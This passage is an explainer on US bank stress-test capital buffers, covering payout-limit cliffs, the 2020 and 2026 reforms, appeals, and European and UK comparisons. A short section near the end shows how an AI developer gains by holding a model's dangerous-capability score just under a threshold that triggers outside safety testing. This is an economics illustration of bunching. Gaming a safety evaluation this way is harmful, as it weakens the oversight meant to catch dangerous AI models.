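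A bank that has to keep all its capital at all times cannot use any of it to absorb losses without breaking a rule. A buffer above the minimum lets the bank take losses in a recession and go on lending, while the payout limits slow the loss of capital. Suppose the invented bank enters a recession at exactly 9.1% and the Fed's projection turns out to be right. Losses take 3.0 points and a year of full dividends would take another 0.6. The bank would end at 5.5%, which is the minimum plus the one-point surcharge. In practice, the limits would reduce the dividend as capital fell, so the bank should end slightly higher.

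### Where the rule still jumps

The SCB rises almost smoothly with the test result. The Fed calculates it to one decimal place, so for the invented bank it moves in steps of $0.5 billion. The payout limits change much more abruptly. The bank may pay out up to $1.2 billion in a quarter if its ratio is just above 7.95%, but only $0.8 billion if its ratio is 7.95%. A difference of a hundredth of a percentage point, or $50 million of capital, can therefore reduce that quarter's payouts by $400 million. The drop is even larger at the top of the buffer, where the bank goes from no limit to a limit of 60% of its profit. If it has been paying out its whole profit, it must cut payouts by $0.8 billion.

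The jump at 4.5% is different because the bank is now breaking a requirement, and for an insured bank the tougher measures of the 1991 law begin. The payout limits do not tighten further, since payouts have already stopped by then.

The 2.5% floor causes the opposite problem, a range in which the test result makes no difference. Consider a cautious bank whose ratio falls by 1.0 point in the test and whose dividends come to 0.4%. The two add up to 1.4%, but its SCB is 2.5%. Reducing its risks further would not lower its requirement. It could take on enough risk to double its projected fall to 2.0 points and still have an SCB of 2.5%.

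The Fed wanted the floor because smaller banks have a flat 2.5% buffer, and without the floor a large bank with a good result could have had a lower requirement than a community bank. But the floor also means that many banks have no reason to improve their results to reduce their buffer. Using data from the 2013 to 2019 tests, the Fed estimated that about half of the results would have produced an SCB above 2.5%. Under CCAR's harsher assumptions, about 90% had shown a fall in capital of more than 2.5%. In the 2026 test, the combined ratio of the 32 banks fell by 1.6 points. A bank with that result would have a buffer above the floor only if its dividends exceeded 0.9% of risk-weighted assets.

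The surcharge also has jumps. One commenter asked for a more finely graded scale to avoid them, but the Fed did not change the surcharge in the 2020 rule.

### How a trivial shortfall could stop every payout

How much a bank may pay out under the 60%, 40% and 20% limits depends on the profit figure they apply to, so the limits can be less gradual than they look. Until 2020 that figure, eligible retained income, was the last four quarters' profit minus what the bank had already paid out. Regulators adopted this definition after the financial crisis, when banks were keeping much of what they earned. By the late 2010s many banks were paying out nearly all of it.

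For a bank that earns $8 billion in a year and pays out $8 billion, the old definition gives zero. The bank may pay out any amount while its capital is just above the requirement, but if it falls short by $1 million, its limit is 60% of zero, so it can pay nothing. The rule's four steps then work as a pass/fail test, and the effect is harshest on a healthy bank that paid out its profits instead of keeping them.

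Joining the buffer to the stress test made this more likely. A flat 2.5% buffer is fixed, so a bank could usually fall into it only by losing capital or by growing. An SCB can also rise, which can put a bank in its buffer even if its capital ratio hasn't changed. Suppose the invented bank has been operating with a thin margin, at a ratio of 9.2%, and its new SCB is 3.8% instead of 3.6%. The full requirement becomes 9.3%. The bank has lost no capital, but under the old definition it could not pay dividends, buy back shares or pay discretionary bonuses.

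Commenters proposed several remedies. Some wanted to measure profit before subtracting payouts. Others wanted to count only what the bank earned after it fell short. A third suggestion was to restrict buybacks first, and to limit pay and dividends only if capital kept falling, since banks tend to cut in that order anyway.

The Fed adopted something close to the first remedy, but only for the upper part of the buffer. The final rule gives the example of a bank with an SCB of 5.5%. If the bank's ratio is 3 points above the minimum, it is inside its buffer but above the flat 2.5% buffer that smaller banks have, so it uses its average quarterly profit over the past year. Below 2.5 points, it must use the old definition, because the Fed did not want large banks to face a gentler rule in that range than smaller banks did.

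Less than three weeks later, after the pandemic had hit financial markets, regulators went further because they feared that banks would cut lending to stay out of their buffers. In the Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2020), the Fed and two other agencies gave every bank the same new definition, the larger of the old measure and average quarterly profit. It took effect on 20 March, before the SCB rule came into force, so the split at 2.5 points never applied. The agencies made the change permanent in October, in the Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rule and Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity Rule* (2020).

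Here is what each version would allow the bank in the Fed's example, if it earns $2 billion a quarter, has paid out all of it and has no surcharge.

| Ratio above the minimum | Payout limit | Old definition | Rule of 4 March 2020 | Rule of 20 March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 points | 60% | 0 | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 3.0 points | 40% | 0 | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 2.4 points | 20% | 0 | 0 | $0.4 billion |
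| 1.0 point | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are the same in all three versions. Only the last gives the gradual decline that they seem to promise.

The smoother rule lets banks pay out more capital. A four-quarter average reacts slowly, so a bank that earned $2 billion in each of three quarters and then lost $1 billion still has an average quarterly profit of $1.25 billion. If its capital were in the top quartile of its buffer, it could pay shareholders $0.75 billion just after a loss. The agencies accepted that the change could slightly reduce banks' capacity to absorb losses under stress. They judged that a sudden ban on payouts would be worse, because a bank close to a ban could avoid it by lending less.

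### Did the new formula lower capital?

Fed governor Lael Brainard had supported the SCB early on but dissented from the final rule. In *Statement by Governor Brainard* (Brainard, 2020), she wanted the two regimes merged without lowering capital overall. She calculated that the rule would cut the CET1 capital large banks were required to hold by $60 billion, or 5%, and that the amount they actually held could fall by $120 billion, or 10%.

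The Board estimated that required CET1 capital would rise by $11 billion, or 1%. It expected an increase of $46 billion for the eight banks with surcharges and a decrease of $35 billion for the others.

The two estimates of required capital can largely be reconciled because the Board averaged over the tests from 2013 to 2019, while Brainard measured the effect on the requirements in force in 2020. The Board's figures for individual years ranged from a fall of $59 billion to a rise of $78 billion, and the low end is almost the same as Brainard's number. The figures vary mainly because the payouts CCAR made banks fund in advance rose a great deal between 2013 and 2019.

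In this example, the invented bank's ratio falls by 3.0 points under either regime and reaches its low point in the last quarter, so CCAR counts all nine quarters of payouts.

| Payouts per quarter | CCAR requirement | SCB requirement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion, all dividends | 4.5 + 3.0 + 0.9 = 8.4% | 4.5 + 3.0 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 8.9% | Up 0.5 points |
| $2 billion, of which $0.75 billion dividends | 4.5 + 3.0 + 3.6 = 11.1% | 4.5 + 3.0 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 9.1% | Down 2.0 points |

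The requirement rises when payouts are low, because the added surcharge outweighs the lighter payout assumption, and falls when payouts are high. Quarles (2020), in *Statement by Vice Chair for Supervision Quarles*, argued that the Fed should judge a capital rule over a whole business cycle rather than at one moment. That is a fair principle for a permanent rule, but Brainard objected partly to the timing. Large banks had been paying out more than they earned for several years, and she thought it was a bad time to let them run down their capital. The Board's analysis also fell short of a full cycle, since it covered seven years that it described as generally favourable.

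Quarles and Brainard disagreed more directly about the margin of capital that banks hold above the requirement in case their profits or requirements change unexpectedly. Quarles said that nothing in the rule gave banks a reason to reduce this margin. Brainard pointed out that many large banks had already told shareholders they were aiming for lower CET1 ratios, which implied that their margins would shrink from nearly 2.5% of risk-weighted assets to just over 1%. Her evidence is stronger. The Board's own analysis also acknowledged that banks might change their margins because the rule changed how test results affected them. That makes sense, because a bank that risks a public objection has good reason to hold a larger margin than one that risks a partial limit on payouts.

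The Board gave separate reasons for each change that lowered requirements. It cut the assumed payouts from nine quarters of dividends and buybacks to four quarters of dividends because the automatic limits would restrict payouts in a recession anyway. For the same reason, several commenters thought even four quarters was too much. They asked that a bank at least be free to pay its planned dividends while its capital ratio was in the part of the buffer it had built up to fund them. Others wanted to keep all nine quarters of dividends and buybacks because some banks had continued both well into the crisis. The Board kept four quarters, partly because dividends are higher in good times, so including them in the buffer makes banks build up more capital before a downturn.

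The second change was to the assumption about the bank's size during the recession. CCAR's model had usually projected that a bank's assets would grow even in a severe downturn, to make sure that the bank could meet the minimum without cutting lending. The new rule assumes that assets stay constant. The invented bank has $45 billion of capital at its low point, which is 9.0% of its $500 billion in risk-weighted assets. If those assets had grown by 5%, the ratio would have been 8.6% and the SCB 0.4 points higher. Tarullo had suggested assuming constant assets in 2016, reasoning that this would still stop banks from planning to survive a recession by lending less.

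The third change dropped the leverage buffer, which some commenters had opposed and others had defended. Quarles argued that if a bank's tightest constraint is a ratio that ignores risk weights, the bank will prefer a risky loan to a Treasury bond, because the loan earns more for the same capital. He also saw little sense in using a detailed projection of risk to set a requirement designed to ignore risk. The ordinary 4% leverage minimum stayed as a backstop.

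Those are good reasons not to make the leverage ratio the main constraint, but the stressed leverage test had mattered in practice. It was the test that Bank of America and Goldman Sachs first failed in 2014, and it protected against mistakes in the risk weights like those made before 2008. Quarles said that removing it would not reduce common equity "by one jot", which is correct for required CET1 capital. But the leverage ratio counts all tier 1 capital, and Brainard noted that large banks met nearly 90% of their tier 1 requirements with CET1. She estimated that required tier 1 capital would fall by about $100 billion, so banks could end up with less common equity even if the CET1 requirement stayed the same. Still, she thought the lighter payout assumption mattered more than the leverage buffer.

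The pandemic tested the argument before the first SCB took effect. In a second *Statement by Governor Brainard*, from June 2020, Brainard (2020) objected to letting large banks keep paying out capital, because doing so could force them to tighten credit or rebuild capital during the recovery. The fall in capital she had feared in March does not appear in the later figures. The banks in the 2019 review had a combined CET1 ratio of 12.2% at the end of that year, and those in the 2026 test started from 12.8%. A 10% cut in CET1 capital would have lowered the earlier figure by about 1.2 points. The comparison is rough because the group of banks and much else changed in those years, and banks might have held even more capital under the old rule.

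## Deciding how much averaging, appeal and judgement to allow

For the invented bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, a test result that is one percentage point worse can add $5 billion to the capital it needs. Some of that point may come from risks the bank took, and the rest from a scenario the Fed wrote or a model it changed. Under CCAR, a bank could complain about this and trim its payouts. Since 2020, however, the result has fed directly into a capital requirement, and in December 2024 the banks' trade associations sued the Fed over how it produces that result.

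### What moves a bank's buffer

The Federal Reserve's *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement*, a proposal from April 2025, lists four reasons why a bank's stress test result changes from one year to the next. The first, and the only one the bank controls, is a change in its own assets, income and costs. The other three are a change in the state of the economy when the test begins, the Fed's new scenario, and the Fed's revisions to its models.

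The state of the economy affects the result partly because unemployment in the Fed's scenarios normally peaks at 10% or more, so it rises further when the test starts from low unemployment. The Fed designed the scenarios this way because borrowers look safest in good times. For banks with large trading operations, changes in the market shock and the trading-partner default can also move the result a good deal.

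The 2026 test shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a change in results. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected higher loan losses than in 2025 because banks had lent more and parts of the scenario were harsher. Interest rates fell by less in the new scenario, which reduced banks' projected gains on securities but raised their projected interest income. Recent profits also raised projected interest income. The extra income more than offset the higher loan losses and smaller securities gains, and the banks' combined CET1 ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 in 2025. The Fed gave the direction of each effect but not its size, so a reader of the announcement can't work out how much of the change came from the banks rather than the scenario.

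A large unexpected increase in its capital requirement is expensive for a bank. It can keep more of its profit or use up the margin it holds above the requirement. If that is not enough, it has to cut its lending or sell new shares, often at a discount because buyers suspect bad news. The Fed already phased in major model changes over two years, but that did nothing about changes in the scenario or the economy.

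### How averaging works

The Fed proposed to use the average fall in capital across the last two tests instead of the fall in the latest one, leaving the dividend add-on and the 2.5% floor unchanged.

In the Fed's example, a bank's capital ratio falls by 3.5 points in one test and 5.5 in the next. The average is 4.5, and dividends worth 1.5% bring the buffer to 6.0%. The latest test alone would have produced a buffer of 7.0%. Dividends stay out of the average because the bank chooses them and can change them after it sees the result.

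In the real stress tests, the banks' combined ratio fell by 2.8 points in 2024, 1.8 in 2025 and 1.6 in 2026. Suppose the invented bank had the same results and planned dividends worth 0.6% of risk-weighted assets each year.

| Test | Fall in the ratio | Two-year average | Buffer from the latest test | Buffer from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.8 | n/a | 3.4% | n/a |
| 2025 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.5% (2.4% before the floor) | 2.9% |
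| 2026 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.5% (2.2% before the floor) | 2.5% (2.3% before the floor) |

Averaging would have spread the drop over two years. After the 2025 test, the bank would have needed $2 billion (0.4 percentage points) more capital than its latest result implied. This would have been a minor annoyance for its shareholders and would have harmed no one else.

Now run the same three results backwards, as if risks were building up, and let the last one repeat.

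| Test | Fall in the ratio | Two-year average | Buffer from the latest test | Buffer from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.6 | n/a | 2.5% (2.2% before the floor) | n/a |
| Year 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.5% (2.4% before the floor) | 2.5% (2.3% before the floor) |
| Year 3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Year 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.4% | 3.4% |

In year 3 the bank's buffer is half a point, or $2.5 billion, smaller than the loss projected in the newest test. It catches up a year later, provided a recession doesn't start first.

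### How much steadier do requirements become?

How much averaging steadies a capital requirement depends on why the test results change. Under a two-year average, the requirement changes each year by half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years before. If a bank's true risk is constant and every test adds a fresh random error, results two years apart differ by about as much as results one year apart, so averaging halves the typical yearly change. If the results rise by the same amount every year, the difference over two years is twice as large as over one, so averaging delays the increases without making them smaller.

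The Federal Reserve recalculated past buffers to see what averaging would have done. These are the average yearly changes, in percentage points:

| Banks | Latest test only | Two-year average | Three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight with surcharges | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Others that take the test every year | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Smaller ones, generally tested every other year | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
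| All | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Average age of the data when the buffer takes effect | 11 months | 15 months | 21 months |

Two-year averaging cuts the volatility of buffers by about 44% for the eight biggest banks, close to the reduction expected if the changes were pure noise. It does much less for the next group, which had by far the largest swings before averaging, and the overall reduction is 17%. Smaller banks gain little because a bank that skips a year of testing has no second recent result to average. These figures are imprecise because they come from only about five years of buffers, with a pandemic in the middle.

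Three-year averaging would have reduced volatility by 40%, but the Fed rejected it because the data would be too old. A bank that had sold a loan portfolio two years earlier would still be holding capital against it, and a bank that had rushed into a risky business would have more time before its requirement rose to reflect the risk. The Fed also proposed to start each year's buffer in January instead of October. This would give banks three more months to comply and bring the average age of the data under the Fed's own plan to 18 months.

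It considered averaging only when results got worse, so that increases in the buffer would take effect slowly and decreases at once. A reasonable argument for this is that raising capital in a hurry is harder than releasing it. But the average buffer would have fallen from 3.88% to 3.73%, and volatility would have fallen no more than with averaging in both directions.

Even symmetrical averaging lowers requirements a little, because of the 2.5% floor. If a bank's result plus dividends alternates between 2.0% and 4.0%, a buffer based on the latest test alternates between 2.5% and 4.0%, for an average of 3.25%. A buffer based on the two-year average is always 3.0%. It is lower because the average includes the 2.0% result in full, whereas the floor would otherwise raise that result to 2.5%. The Fed estimated the effect across all banks at 0.06 percentage points.

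The larger effect on capital may come from the margin banks hold above their requirements. The Fed expected banks with steadier requirements to hold a smaller margin, and counted this as a benefit because they could lend more. So a change that barely affects required capital could still reduce the capital banks actually have. Quarles and Brainard argued about this in 2020, and the same argument applies to averaging.

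Averaging also needs an exception for banks that have changed substantially. If a bank has just merged with another, last year's result describes a different company. The Fed therefore proposed to use only the new result when it recalculates a buffer after a merger or some other major change.

### From the lawsuit to the final rules

On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek comment on changes to make the test more transparent and requirements less volatile, citing changes in administrative law as a reason. Bank trade associations sued soon afterwards, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*. They argued that the Fed should publish its proposed scenarios and models for comment before using them, as US agencies generally must with a new regulation.

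The complaint had more force after 2020 than it would have had in 2009. A supervisor who uses a model to help form an opinion of a bank is exercising judgement. But if the model's output becomes the bank's legal requirement, changing the model changes the requirement and starts to look like rewriting a regulation without telling anyone. Fed governor Michael Barr, who opposed publishing the models, accepted the connection. His *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) argues that the legal case for publishing them would disappear if the test no longer fed into the stress capital buffer.

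In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging stress test results to smooth changes in banks' capital buffers, but it had not adopted the proposal when that year's results arrived. Most banks above the floor got a lower buffer and only one got a higher one, as Mondaq's *Federal Reserve announces individual capital requirements for large banks* reported, and total CET1 requirements ranged from 7.0% to 16.0%. The Fed said in August that it would average the 2025 results with those of 2024 if it finalised the proposal. It never did, so banks received the whole reduction at once that autumn.

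In October 2025 the Fed proposed to disclose more about its stress test and invite public comment on it. Under the yearly timetable described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing* (2025), the Fed would publish proposed scenarios by 15 October, allow at least 30 days for comments, issue final scenarios by 15 February, and publish full documentation of the models by 15 May. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said the programme had suffered since its inception from limited transparency, unreasonable volatility and "the absence of any meaningful appeals process", the ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. The Federal Reserve (2025) also published a statement supporting the proposals on the grounds that outside comments would help the Board improve its models and scenarios.

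The Fed was then about to run the 2026 test on models it had just offered to correct. In February 2026 it decided to leave existing buffers in place until 2027, when it could use models that took the comments into account (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr cast the only vote against. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026), he objected to holding banks at "outdated levels" when the rules called for an update. He dissented separately from that year's scenarios and model changes, which he thought made the test too mild.

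Those two dissents are in tension. The frozen buffers mostly reflected the 2025 test, in which capital fell slightly more than in 2026, so an update would probably have lowered requirements a little. Barr still wanted to use current information. He had a point about individual banks, because a freeze shields banks that have become riskier from higher requirements and gives no relief to those that have become safer.

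The results published in June did not affect banks' capital requirements. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, noted that the fall in capital was the smallest since the 2020 reform. The projected losses included about $200 billion on credit cards, $160 billion on business loans and $75 billion on commercial property. Large banks then paid out more in dividends and buybacks than the previous record from 2019.

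The Board adopted the reforms at the end of September 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) voting record dates the vote to 29 September, with six in favour and Barr against, and the announcement followed the next day. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, gives the two main elements as yearly comment on scenarios and models, and two-year averaging. A fuller account in Chinese, by 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, describes the final rules as largely the same as the 2025 proposals and adds some details:

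- Averaging starts in 2028, so that both tests in the first average will have used models open to public comment.
- Banks with large trading books will face two versions of the market shock each year, and the one that produces the larger loss will count.
- The Fed is still taking comments on a change to how it models income other than interest.

The Fed now expects yearly changes in requirements to fall by about half, with no material effect on their overall level. That estimate covers the whole package, including the changes to scenarios and the calendar, so the full reduction should not be credited to averaging. In April 2025, the Fed estimated a 17% reduction from averaging.

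### What the critics expect to go wrong

Barr's first objection to public comment is that the Fed will make fewer model changes, and make them later, if every important change has to go through a proposal, a comment period and a final decision. He gives the example of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies. Their supervisory stress test had become formulaic before 2008 and missed the risks building up in housing, and both companies had to be rescued.

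Barr also expects the comments to push in one direction, because banks have good reason to complain about models that overstate their losses but none to mention models that understate them. If the Fed corrects the errors it hears about, banks could end up with too little capital even if each correction is fair. He is also concerned about gaming, and compares full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". In his October dissent, published by the Federal Reserve (2025), he predicted that banks would put less work into their own risk management and concentrate on the Fed's models.

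The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* counts just five comments, which it describes as thoughtful. That is too few to show whether banks will dominate the process, and banks had little money at stake in the 2026 scenarios once the Fed had frozen the buffers. But it is hard to see who else would spend weeks studying a model of credit card losses. A regulator that wants balanced comments on something this technical may have to pay people outside the industry to write them.

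The case for disclosure is stronger than Barr allows in one respect. The Fed had built, run and been the main judge of the models that decided how many billions in capital each bank needed, and an error in a secret model can last for years. The GAO had already faulted the Fed for not knowing enough about how its own modelling choices affected results. Outsiders will find some real mistakes, but they will choose which ones to report.

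The Levy Economics Institute objects instead to the combination of averaging and the test itself. It agrees that averaging is neutral when results fluctuate without a trend, but points out that they have recently followed one. Projected falls in capital have become smaller since 2024 because higher interest rates have helped raise projected income, not because projected losses have shrunk. The test counts that extra income but misses much of the fall in the market value of the bonds and fixed-rate loans a bank already owns, which high rates also cause, because regulatory capital only partly reflects those losses until the bank sells.

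While projected falls are shrinking, averaging offsets a little of this by keeping requirements slightly higher than the latest test alone would. If the Fed later fixes the test and the projected falls grow, averaging will delay the increase just when the overlooked risk has become visible. The delay, shown in the reversed example above, affects only half of the increase and lasts one year. A test that misses the risk altogether is a much bigger problem than that delay, as the institute says.

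Barr's dissent from the final rules was broader. He warned that they would significantly weaken the test and, through it, the banks. *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (Barr, 2026) had already argued that the stress test changes and a separate set of capital proposals from March would together lower the common equity that banks must have. The Fed maintains that the stress test reforms alone will not materially change the total. These claims can both be true, because Barr's also counts the March proposals. Whether the new models are milder than the old ones will not be clear until the 2027 and 2028 results are available.

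Some critics would break the link between the test and the requirement. Barr proposed this in September 2025. The Fed would set buffers by ordinary regulation, leaving most banks at 2.5% and adding something for the risks in the largest banks' trading books. It could then run whatever scenarios it liked, change its models when it needed to, and go on publishing each bank's results. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, makes a similar proposal in 鲍's account. Appel regards the test as increasingly empty as a way of setting capital, and would use it to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and press them to make corrections. (The name Christopher Appel appears among the staff contacts on the Fed's own averaging proposal.)

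This would remove the legal reason for publishing the models and end the volatility problem. But two banks of the same type would have the same buffer even if one would lose three times as much in a recession. Barr admits that requirements would be less tailored, and he would let the Board impose individual requirements by order in exceptional cases. The idea would work only if the Board used that power. It would then again have to decide, case by case, whether to confront a weak bank, which the formula had spared it from doing.

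### Correcting one bank's result

A formula produces a wrong answer when the data or the model is wrong, so the Fed lets a bank request reconsideration of its preliminary buffer within 15 calendar days of receiving it.

Morgan Stanley did this in 2025, and its request was still pending when the Fed published final requirements for the other banks at the end of August. On 30 September, one day before the new buffers took effect, the Board voted unanimously to reduce Morgan Stanley's from 5.1% to 4.3%. American Banker's *Fed lowers Morgan Stanley's stress capital requirement* attributes the cut to an overestimate of potential losses on a portfolio of "fair value option" loans, which a bank carries at their current market value instead of the amount it lent.

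For the invented bank, a change of 0.8 points would be $4 billion. A single portfolio at one bank had caused an error that size. Less than a month later, Bowman remarked on the lack of a meaningful appeals process, so a successful request had evidently not resolved that concern. The Board was reviewing its own calculation without an independent body.

Barr voted for the change but said he looked forward to the Board also adjusting requirements "when they are too low". He had identified the weakness in the procedure, which is that banks have no reason to challenge errors in their favour. Suppose two banks should each have a buffer of 3.5%, but errors give one 4.0% and the other 3.0%. The first asks for reconsideration and gets 3.5%, while the second does not ask and stays at 3.0%. The average buffer falls from 3.5% to 3.25%, so the banks as a group have too little capital even though each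 individual decision was correct. An appeals process therefore needs someone other than the firm to look for errors in the firm's favour.

Averaging spreads an uncorrected error over more years, with a smaller effect in each. In a two-year average, Morgan Stanley's extra 0.8 points would have added 0.4 points in each year. Under the Fed's proposal, a bank may challenge only the current year's result, so a bank that misses a mistake in the first year cannot challenge it in the second, when it still affects the average.

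### Europe gave up the pass mark

European supervisors also began with a pass/fail test. Before taking over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) reviewed the assets of 130 banks and stress-tested them. To pass, a bank had to keep a CET1 ratio of at least 8% if the economy developed as forecast and 5.5% in a severe downturn. Based on their accounts for the end of 2013, 25 banks fell short, by about €25 billion in total. Twelve of them had already raised enough capital during 2014, and the others had up to nine months to cover their shortfalls.

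As with SCAP, the amount a failing bank had to raise depended on how far short it fell, so the obligation was graded even though the headlines were about passing and failing. The pass marks were useful in 2014, when investors doubted whole banking systems and the authorities needed to say which banks were short of capital.

For the next EU-wide test, in 2016, the European Banking Authority dropped the pass mark. Banks had raised a lot of capital by then, and supervisors wanted the results to inform their regular yearly review of each bank. But the results were still public, so investors could apply their own pass mark. The Italian bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena ended the adverse scenario with a CET1 ratio of minus 2.4%. On the day the results came out, it announced a plan to raise €5 billion. The plan collapsed that December, and the Italian state rescued the bank in 2017.

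The ECB now uses stress test results to set Pillar 2 Guidance, an amount of CET1 capital it expects a bank to hold on top of its requirements and buffers. It first places the bank in one of several buckets according to how far its CET1 ratio falls under stress. Each bucket has a range of possible guidance, and the bank's supervisors then choose a figure, normally within that range. They can take into account, for example, that the bank has sold a risky business since the test, or that it has a weakness the scenario did not test.

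The ranges overlap, so it matters much less which side of a boundary a bank lands on. As an invented example, suppose a fall of less than 4 points leads to guidance of between 0% and 1%, and a fall of 4 to 8 points leads to between 0.5% and 2%. A bank that falls by 3.9 points and one that falls by 4.1 are in different buckets, but supervisors can give both of them 0.8%. Under a fixed table with one figure for each bucket, that difference of 0.2 points could have given the second bank a much higher figure.

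A euro area bank that drops into its ordinary buffers faces automatic limits on payouts, much like an American one. Because guidance is not a requirement, a bank that is below its guidance but still above those buffers faces no such limits. Its supervisor will ask why it fell short and what it plans to do, and can make the guidance binding if the bank repeatedly fails to meet it.

### Britain keeps the result between the bank and its supervisor

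In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets a "PRA buffer" for individual banks. It takes the fall in a bank's capital ratio under stress and subtracts the general buffers already meant to cover such a fall. If the ratio would fall by 5 percentage points and those buffers come to 4, the PRA buffer starts at 1 percentage point. Supervisors then adjust that figure based on what they know about the bank.

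Supervisors can also require more capital from a poorly managed bank. The PRA's policy has allowed it to add 10% to 40% to a bank's basic CET1 requirement if the bank's risk management or governance is seriously weak. On the 4.5% minimum alone, that is 0.45 to 1.8 percentage points. This gives supervisors a graded response to the problem that led the Fed to object to Citigroup's plan in 2014. They still have to judge the quality of a bank's management, but they have more choices than doing nothing or announcing a failure.

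The PRA expects banks not to disclose the buffer. A bank may use it in a downturn without triggering automatic payout limits, but must then agree a plan to rebuild it. However, the Bank of England has published each bank's test results against a minimum, and when Royal Bank of Scotland fell below its minimum in 2016, it had to produce a revised capital plan.

| | US stress capital buffer | ECB Pillar 2 Guidance | UK PRA buffer |
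|---|---|---|---|
| Who turns the result into a number | A formula, subject to reconsideration | Supervisors, within a range set by the bucket | Supervisors, starting from the fall under stress |
| Does the authority publish it for each bank? | Yes | No | No |
| What happens if the bank falls below it | Automatic payout limits | Questions from the supervisor, who may take further action | Closer supervision and a plan to rebuild it |

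Of the three, only the American buffer binds automatically, which is why banks sued over the American models and the Fed has had to specify exactly how to average results. A supervisor setting European guidance or a PRA buffer can allow for a result that looks like a fluke. The Fed needs a rule for this, and averaging also slows its response to correct results.

Judgement makes it easier to use a poor test. If a model fits an unusual bank poorly, a European supervisor can adjust the figure up or down without waiting for the bank to appeal. At least on paper, this removes the bias in comments and appeals that Barr complained about. Judgement also lets the authority change its scenarios freely, since no payout depends directly on them.

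However, outsiders can't check the ECB's decisions. If it treats a politically important bank leniently, investors can't compare that bank's guidance with other banks' guidance. The bank may also find it hard to predict next year's figure or to show that this year's is unfair. And a supervisor who doubts a bank has to act on that doubt in a meeting with people who will argue back, whereas the American payout limits apply automatically. European guidance is a safer use of a noisy test only if the supervisor is willing to enforce it.

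## Predicting how firms behave near a threshold

A firm that knows the trigger rule can act before the test. It may reduce its risks, stop growing, or look for a way to improve its result without any real change. Which of these is worthwhile depends on the shape of the rule. Economists have studied the question mostly in income tax, where cliffs and slopes are common and millions of people respond to them.

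### Why stopping just short can pay

Suppose an AI model's score on a dangerous-capability test rises with its general ability, so with each extra point the product is worth $6 million more. A rule requires 60 days of outside testing before release if the model scores 50 or higher. Each day of delay costs the developer $0.5 million, so crossing the threshold costs $30 million. For now, assume the test measures the model perfectly.

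| Score the model would otherwise reach | Value of the points past 50 | Cost of crossing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | $6 million | $30 million | Stop just below 50 |
| 54 | $24 million | $30 million | Stop just below 50 |
| 57 | $42 million | $30 million | Go on |
| 62 | $72 million | $30 million | Go on |

If J is the cost of crossing and v is the value of each further point, the two choices are equally good at a distance of:

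J ÷ v = 30 ÷ 6 = 5 points past the threshold

A developer whose model would otherwise score between 50 and 55 does better to keep the score just under 50. There should therefore be no models in that range and a cluster just below it, which economists call bunching. The developer of the most capable model in the table, which would score 62, leaves the model unchanged, does the 60 days of testing and releases it.

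If required testing instead rose by two days for every point above 40, with no sudden jump at a threshold, each point would cost the developer $1 million and still be worth $6 million, so no developer would hold back. In practice, the value of another point probably falls as a model improves. Each developer would then stop once the next point was worth less than $1 million, slightly earlier than without the rule, and scores would not cluster at any particular value.

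Under a stepped rule with three jumps of $10 million each, developers would have a reason to avoid the first 1.7 points after each threshold. The bank payout limits also change abruptly at the quartile edges.

### Working out what a rule costs from the crowd below it

Suppose that without the rule, 100 models would be spread evenly between scores of 40 and 60, with five per point. An economist who has never seen the developers' accounts counts 25 more models than expected just under 50. At five per point, those 25 models must have come from a range five points wide. If a point is worth $6 million, the rule costs 5 × $6 million, or $30 million.

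The method requires two things that nobody can observe directly: how the scores would have been distributed without the rule, and how much a point is worth. Its advantage is that the economist does not have to ask firms what the rule costs them, which they have reason to overstate.

Emmanuel Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, applied the idea to US tax returns. A kink is an income level where the tax on the next dollar changes but the total bill doesn't jump. Saez found clear bunching at the first kink of the earned income tax credit, a subsidy for low-paid workers. Almost all of it came from the self-employed, who could control the income they reported. People whose employers reported their wages to the tax authority hardly bunched at all. The self-employed may have changed how much they worked or only how much they declared, and tax returns don't show which.

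A cliff also leaves a gap just above the threshold, which provides a second piece of evidence. In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (2013), Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem studied income tax in Pakistan, where moving into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. Someone who earned slightly more could take home less. Nobody who understood the schedule and could choose their income freely would have stayed just above a cut-off, yet most taxpayers in those ranges did. Kleven and Waseem used the taxpayers who remained in the gap to estimate how strongly people would respond if they all understood the schedule and could adjust their income freely.

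A regulator who sees little bunching soon after a rule takes effect should therefore be slow to conclude that the rule costs firms little, because they may not have worked out how to avoid it yet.

### Banks just below $10 billion and $50 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set several asset thresholds at which a US bank's obligations increased sharply. A bank with more than $10 billion of assets had to run yearly stress tests, report to a new consumer protection agency, set up a risk committee and accept a cap on its debit card fees. Above $50 billion, it faced further capital and liquidity rules and more stress testing, and had to plan for its own failure.

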